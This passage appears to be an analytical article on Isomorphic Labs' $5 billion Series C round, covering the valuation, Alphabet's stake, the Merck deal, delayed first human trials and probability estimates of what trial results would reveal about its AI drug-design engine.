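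On November 17 Isomorphic Labs announced a $5 billion Series C led by Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, two Californian firms best known for backing technology companies. Andreessen Horowitz, another large Californian venture firm, also invested, as did several new investors that Isomorphic didn't name. All seven investors from May bought shares again. Isomorphic called Alphabet's investment significant but gave no figure.

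This is better evidence of outside demand than the May round, which an existing shareholder led. Greenoaks and Sequoia had no announced stake to protect, and they had to agree on a price for a company with no clinical results. But the amounts they invested aren't public. A lead investor negotiates the terms and usually writes one of the largest checks, but Alphabet also took part and may have invested more than either of them.

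Andreessen Horowitz has also backed Boltz, one of Isomorphic's competitors, so it seems to be betting that some AI drug design company will succeed, not necessarily that Isomorphic has the best models.

Isomorphic said the round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than $5 billion. Investors who expect to get only part of what they ask for have a reason to ask for more, so the claim is weak evidence of demand without the price and the size of the excess.

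### What share of the company $5 billion buys

Isomorphic declined to disclose its valuation, according to Reuters, as cited by MoveTheNeedle.news. Pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) put the company's paper value at an estimated $50 billion, probably relying on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, who spoke before the deal closed. The figure is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it.

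It is also unclear whether the $50 billion includes the new cash:

- If it is a post-money valuation, the investors bought 5 ÷ 50 = 10% of the company.
- If it is a pre-money valuation, they bought 5 ÷ (50 + 5) ≈ 9.1%, and the company is now valued at $55 billion.

Either way, the price is about 13 times what investors paid for Chai in July and roughly 60 times Iambic's value at its October listing, although Iambic already had a drug in Phase 1.

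Alphabet keeps control whether or not it bought shares in the November round. It held at least 75% of Isomorphic in August, so it would still own at least 67.5% if it had bought none. To maintain a 75% stake, it would have had to buy 75% of the new shares, or $3.75 billion of the $5 billion.

The UK company register may eventually provide some evidence of who paid. If Alphabet drops out of the register's top band, for holders of 75% or more, outsiders must have supplied more than $1.25 billion. If Alphabet stays in that band, we learn almost nothing, because an owner that started with 90% could have bought no shares and still have 81%.

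Isomorphic probably didn't need the cash yet, since the May round would have lasted for years even if the company was losing several hundred million dollars a year. But a high valuation is itself a reason to raise money. At $50 billion, Isomorphic gave up about 10% of its shares for $5 billion, half of what it would have given up at $25 billion.

Raising money before the first trial also removes the risk that a bad result lowers the share price. A company sure of a good result would rather wait, since it could then raise the same amount by selling fewer shares. The timing therefore suggests that Isomorphic isn't sure, though hardly any drug company is.

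### A round at a nervous time for AI companies

*Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026) reports that Isomorphic announced its round while turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia was worrying some AI companies. Isomorphic still raised about as much as Bloomberg's sources had expected.

The new investors did not withdraw or shrink the round, although a nervous investor had an excuse to do either. The round is therefore slightly stronger evidence that money was available than it would have been in a calmer month. *Alphabet's biolab in funding talks at $40B valuation* (Gonzalez, 2026) had described the October talks as a sign of strong investor appetite, which evidently lasted into November.

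The $50 billion figure comes from the talks, though, and the final price may have been different, so not much more can be concluded from it. The announcement would have looked the same if the investors had negotiated the price down to $40 billion.

Venture firms also invest money that their own backers promised earlier, so they still have money to invest when the stock market falls. A downturn usually reaches private companies later, as it did after the boom of 2021. A better test will be whether lesser-known AI companies can raise money in 2027.

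### What changed in the company's plans

Isomorphic had earmarked the money it raised in May for IsoDDE, its drug programs and hiring. In November it added a plan to work with partners on understanding how diseases arise. This could help with choosing drug targets, a problem that designing better molecules doesn't solve. The company didn't name the partners or describe the work, so it's too early to tell how serious the plan is.

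Hassabis also told Bloomberg that the company would move beyond small molecules into "pretty much all modalities", including large biological drugs, according to Dina. He said it had "very secure compute pipelines", presumably in part because its parent designs its own AI chips, and he apparently didn't expect Nvidia's troubles to hold it up.

Hassabis has more time for Isomorphic than he did in May. On August 5 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind's daily operations. Hassabis continues to lead Isomorphic (Axios, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*), and he wrote that the change would let him spend time "leaning into" his work there (quoted in eNCA, 2026, *Google-parent Alphabet shakes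 up AI division*). Some later articles missed the change, including Dina's of November 5, which still described him as running Google DeepMind too.

This is good news for investors who were betting on Hassabis. But John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with him for AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic in June, according to eNCA. Anthropic now develops its own drugs, which makes it a competitor of Isomorphic.

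### The Merck deal

Two days after announcing the round, Isomorphic signed a research deal with Merck, the American drug company known as MSD outside the United States and Canada. The deal covers small molecules against one cancer target, which the companies didn't name. Isomorphic will supply designs from IsoDDE, and Merck will handle everything from preclinical testing to sales, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026).

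Merck will pay an undisclosed amount upfront, followed by milestone payments and royalties if the work succeeds. One target is a small commitment for a company of Merck's size, so the deal is weak evidence that Merck is convinced. It also does not independently confirm the investors' judgment, because such deals take months to negotiate and the investors may well have known that this one was coming.

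Merck will also provide data for IsoDDE. Isomorphic already keeps separate versions of its models for work with partners, so Merck's data may improve only the version that Merck uses, without helping Isomorphic's other projects.

The deal also gives Isomorphic the option to pay part of the development costs in return for higher royalties. Suppose it could make a single payment of $45 million, half the cost of a Phase 3 program, to raise its royalty from 8% to 12%. If the drug then sold $1 billion a year, the higher royalty would bring in an extra $40 million a year. About half of the drugs that enter Phase 3 win approval, so this would be an attractive bet only after good Phase 2 results.

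These terms are invented, but they show why a large cash reserve is useful. When BenevolentAI was running out of money, it would have had to turn down an option like this, however promising the drug.

### A first trial that keeps moving

Isomorphic's executives have been talking about a first human trial since early 2025. In July of that year Colin Murdoch, then the company's president, said "We're getting very close" (Nolan, 2025, *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI*). In April 2026 his successor, Jaderberg, said at a WIRED event that the company was getting ready to test drugs in people, according to AI Directory. The table lists these and other public statements.

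| When | Who | Statement about human trials |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Hassabis | First trial by the end of 2025 |
| July 2025 | Murdoch | "Very close", and hiring staff for trials |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | First trials by the end of 2026 |
| April 2026 | Jaderberg | Getting ready for trials |
| May 2026 | Series B announcement | Programs moving toward trials, with no date |
| July 2026 | Company website | Lead internal programs "advancing towards the clinic" |
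| November 2, 2026 | Jaderberg | Drugs still in preclinical stages |
| November 17, 2026 | Hassabis | No new date, but more to announce in 2027 |

According to Dina, Hassabis declined to give Bloomberg an updated target on November 17 and said instead that the company was on track with its regulatory submissions. In January he had been talking about starting trials, which can begin months after a company files its application. Three days after the Bloomberg interview, AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026) still listed the end of 2026 as the company's goal, though Hassabis had not repeated it.

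By early December there was no news of a trial application or a first dose. Isomorphic may have filed anyway, because the FDA keeps trial applications confidential unless the company reveals them, and US law doesn't require companies to register Phase 1 trials publicly. But a company normally has to wait 30 days after filing with the FDA before it can start a trial, so Isomorphic would have had to file by about December 1 to treat anyone in the United States by December 31. Other countries have different rules, so the company could still meet its target, but I don't expect it to.

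#### Is Isomorphic late?

Isomorphic Labs' first trial is late by the company's own forecasts, which have been too optimistic for almost two years. In early 2025 the company expected the trial to start in less than a year, and in January 2026 it expected the same again. The next date it gives will probably also be too early.

Isomorphic isn't late by the industry's standards. A drug project usually takes two and a half to four years to produce a candidate, by Insilico's estimate, and preclinical testing takes another 31 months on average, for a total of roughly five to six and a half years. A company that started its first project in February 2021, when Isomorphic was founded, would on average enter trials between early 2026 and late 2027. Isomorphic had only 43 employees in 2022, so its own programs probably started later than that.

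But an average pace is a little awkward for a company that advertises speed. Jaderberg wrote in September that IsoDDE can search for new molecules in days, according to Dina. Even if that is true, it may not bring the first trial much closer. Chemists still have to make the molecules, laboratories have to test them in animals for months, and a factory has to produce enough of the drug to a standard that regulators accept for human use.

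Isomorphic hasn't explained the delay. A candidate may have proved toxic in animals, which happens to every drug company. Isomorphic may have replaced its first candidates with better ones as IsoDDE improved, which would be a good reason to wait. Or the early dates may have come from executives who knew more about AI than about preparing a trial.

Isomorphic hasn't published the "positive preclinical results" it mentioned in November either. MoveTheNeedle.news noted that the announcement contained no data, no first candidate and no date for treating patients. On November 2 Jaderberg described the company as being in its "first innings", but he also said "Our hypothesis has been proven", according to Dina. These statements are consistent only if the hypothesis was that AI can design good molecules in the laboratory, because nobody has yet tested whether it can design better medicines.

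### What investors, partners and competitors expect

Isomorphic has to achieve more to justify a higher valuation. An investor who invested at a $50 billion valuation and wants 12% a year needs the company to be worth about $155 billion in ten years, before dilution from new shares. Benchmark scores and research deals are unlikely to be enough for that. In *The Oncology Advantage*, written for the venture firm Alumni Ventures, Giani (2026) calls the May round a substantial bet on better prediction but adds that clinical results will determine how much of the promise holds up.

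Alphabet can wait almost indefinitely, but a venture fund typically lasts about ten years, roughly as long as one drug takes to develop. Venture firms may therefore want to sell shares or see a stock market listing well before Isomorphic has an approved medicine, and buyers will then ask for trial results.

Drug companies put less pressure on Isomorphic over the trial date because they control much of the schedule. Under the deal with Johnson & Johnson, which Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on January 20, Isomorphic makes the predictions and designs, while Johnson & Johnson runs the experiments and takes programs forward. The first person to take a drug designed with IsoDDE could therefore be in a partner's trial. Partners also see the laboratory results years before the public does, so a partner's decision to quietly end its collaboration, or to expand it as Novartis did, would be informative.

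Among Isomorphic's competitors, Insilico has a drug in Phase 3, and Iambic and Generate have gone public. OpenAI has backed Chai and released its own life sciences model, according to Dina. If one of these companies gets a convincing Phase 2 result first, Isomorphic will find it harder to claim that it leads the field, however well its models score on benchmarks.

Dogum, who edits the trade publication Drug Discovery Online, expects AI to help produce better drugs faster but is "highly doubtful" that it will cure most diseases within ten years. Isomorphic's stated mission is to solve all disease, though it hasn't promised to do this by 2036.

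### "Hundreds of drugs a year"

The company responds that people shouldn't judge it by its first drug. Hassabis told Bloomberg that the company was building "a platform to do hundreds of drugs a year". In July, the company quoted him on its website as saying that success "isn't just coming up with one medicine".

Hassabis said in November that more than 20 programs were underway, up from 17 in May. The total includes work for partners. A program is a project to find a drug for a target, and it may not have produced a molecule worth testing yet. Isomorphic hasn't disclosed how many programs are close to trials.

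"Hundreds of drugs a year" would be an enormous number. The FDA approves only about 50 new medicines in a typical year, from all companies combined. Hassabis probably meant designs or candidates, but even these are expensive to test. At the average cost of $18.9 million for preclinical testing and Phase 1, taking 200 drugs a year through both would cost:

200 × $18.9 million ≈ $3.8 billion a year

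The whole Series C would last about 16 months. Isomorphic could do this only if other companies paid for most of the testing. That fits its plan in 2025, when, according to Nolan, Murdoch told Fortune that it aimed to license its own drugs to other companies after early trials. In November the company said it was building its own infrastructure for clinical development, so it may now intend to keep some drugs longer.

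If Isomorphic sells its drugs after Phase 1, outsiders may find it harder to judge its platform. The buyers will run the Phase 2 trials, and they may drop a drug for reasons other than failure, such as its cost or a change of strategy.

### If 20 drugs entered trials

The mathematics behind the platform argument is sound. Suppose 20 of Isomorphic's drugs entered Phase 1 and each had a 10% chance of approval, the figure the company uses for ordinary drugs. Its head of drug design, Rebecca Paul, has said that 90% of compounds that enter the clinic "don't come out the other side", according to preipomedia, in *The Breakdown*.

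On average, two of the 20 drugs would win approval. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one approval is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If each drug has a 10% chance of approval, a company with 20 drugs has an 88% chance of at least one approval. This is the main attraction of a platform for investors.

The calculation assumes, however, that the drugs fail independently, which is doubtful when the same engine designed all of them. If IsoDDE tends to underestimate a certain kind of toxicity, or favors molecules that the liver breaks down too quickly, the same flaw could ruin many drugs. Twenty companies with different methods would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

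To see how much this matters, suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. Either the engine is good and each drug has an 18% chance, or it has a hidden flaw and each has a 2% chance. The average is still 10%, and the expected number of approvals is still two. But the chance of at least one approval is lower:

1 − (0.5 × 0.82²⁰ + 0.5 × 0.98²⁰) ≈ 0.66

Because the 20 drugs share an engine, they are more likely to succeed or fail together. This raises the chance of no approvals from 12% to 34%, and the chance of five or more from 4% to 14%.

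The real correlation is probably weaker than in this example. Many drugs fail because their target doesn't matter in the disease, and a wrong target in cancer is weak evidence about a different target in an immune disorder. Partners also choose some of the targets, so Isomorphic's mistakes in choosing targets can't affect every program. Isomorphic's cash makes it less likely that one failure will end its other programs by cutting off funding, as nearly happened at BenevolentAI, which had less money.

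### What one good trial would show

If Isomorphic's first drug passes Phase 1, how much should that change anyone's mind about the engine?

The optimistic case is that because IsoDDE better predicts how proteins change shape and where they have hidden pockets, it will lead to drugs that work more often. Dubach considers this "plausible but unproven". A starting estimate is therefore a 50% chance that IsoDDE doubles the Phase 2 success rate, from 28% to 56%, and a 50% chance that it is no better than other companies' AI.

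Other companies' AI-discovered drugs already pass Phase 1 about 75% of the time, by Roland's count. Drugs from the better engine might pass 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one success raises the probability that the engine is better from 50% to only 52%:

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.75) ≈ 0.52

Both kinds of engine would usually pass this test, so passing it hardly distinguishes them. Even if the alternative were an ordinary drug developer with a 47% Phase 1 success rate, a pass would raise the probability only to 63%. A failure wouldn't be very informative either, since with the first pair of numbers it would lower the probability only from 50% to 44%.

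One Phase 2 success would be worth more, because the better engine is twice as likely to produce it:

0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.28) ≈ 0.67

Several results would be worth much more. Suppose six of Isomorphic's drugs finish Phase 2 and four succeed. The chance of a particular sequence of four successes and two failures is 0.56⁴ × 0.44² ≈ 0.0190 with the better engine and 0.28⁴ × 0.72² ≈ 0.0032 with the ordinary one. The probability that the engine is better is then:

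0.0190 ÷ (0.0190 + 0.0032) ≈ 0.86

The same calculation gives the other possible outcomes.

| Successes in six Phase 2 trials | Probability that the engine doubles the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 6 | 98% |

Six trials might still not settle the question, because the better engine would most often produce three or four successes and an ordinary one would produce at least three about 22% of the time. The starting figure of 50% is also a guess, and a skeptic who starts at 20% would reach only about 60% after four successes in six.

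If Isomorphic mostly makes better versions of drugs for proven targets, its Phase 2 success rate should be high even if its design engine is ordinary. Those drugs could still make money, as zasocitinib probably will. But four successes against targets that chemists had given up on would be far stronger evidence for IsoDDE than four against targets that already have approved drugs.

Phase 1 and Phase 2 together take about five years on average, so a drug that enters trials in 2027 would finish Phase 2 around 2032. Isomorphic's cancer programs could provide useful evidence sooner. Phase 1 cancer trials usually enroll patients instead of healthy volunteers, so doctors can measure whether tumors shrink. If several patients whose cancer had stopped responding to other drugs improved on one of Isomorphic's, that would be much more informative than an ordinary Phase 1 success.
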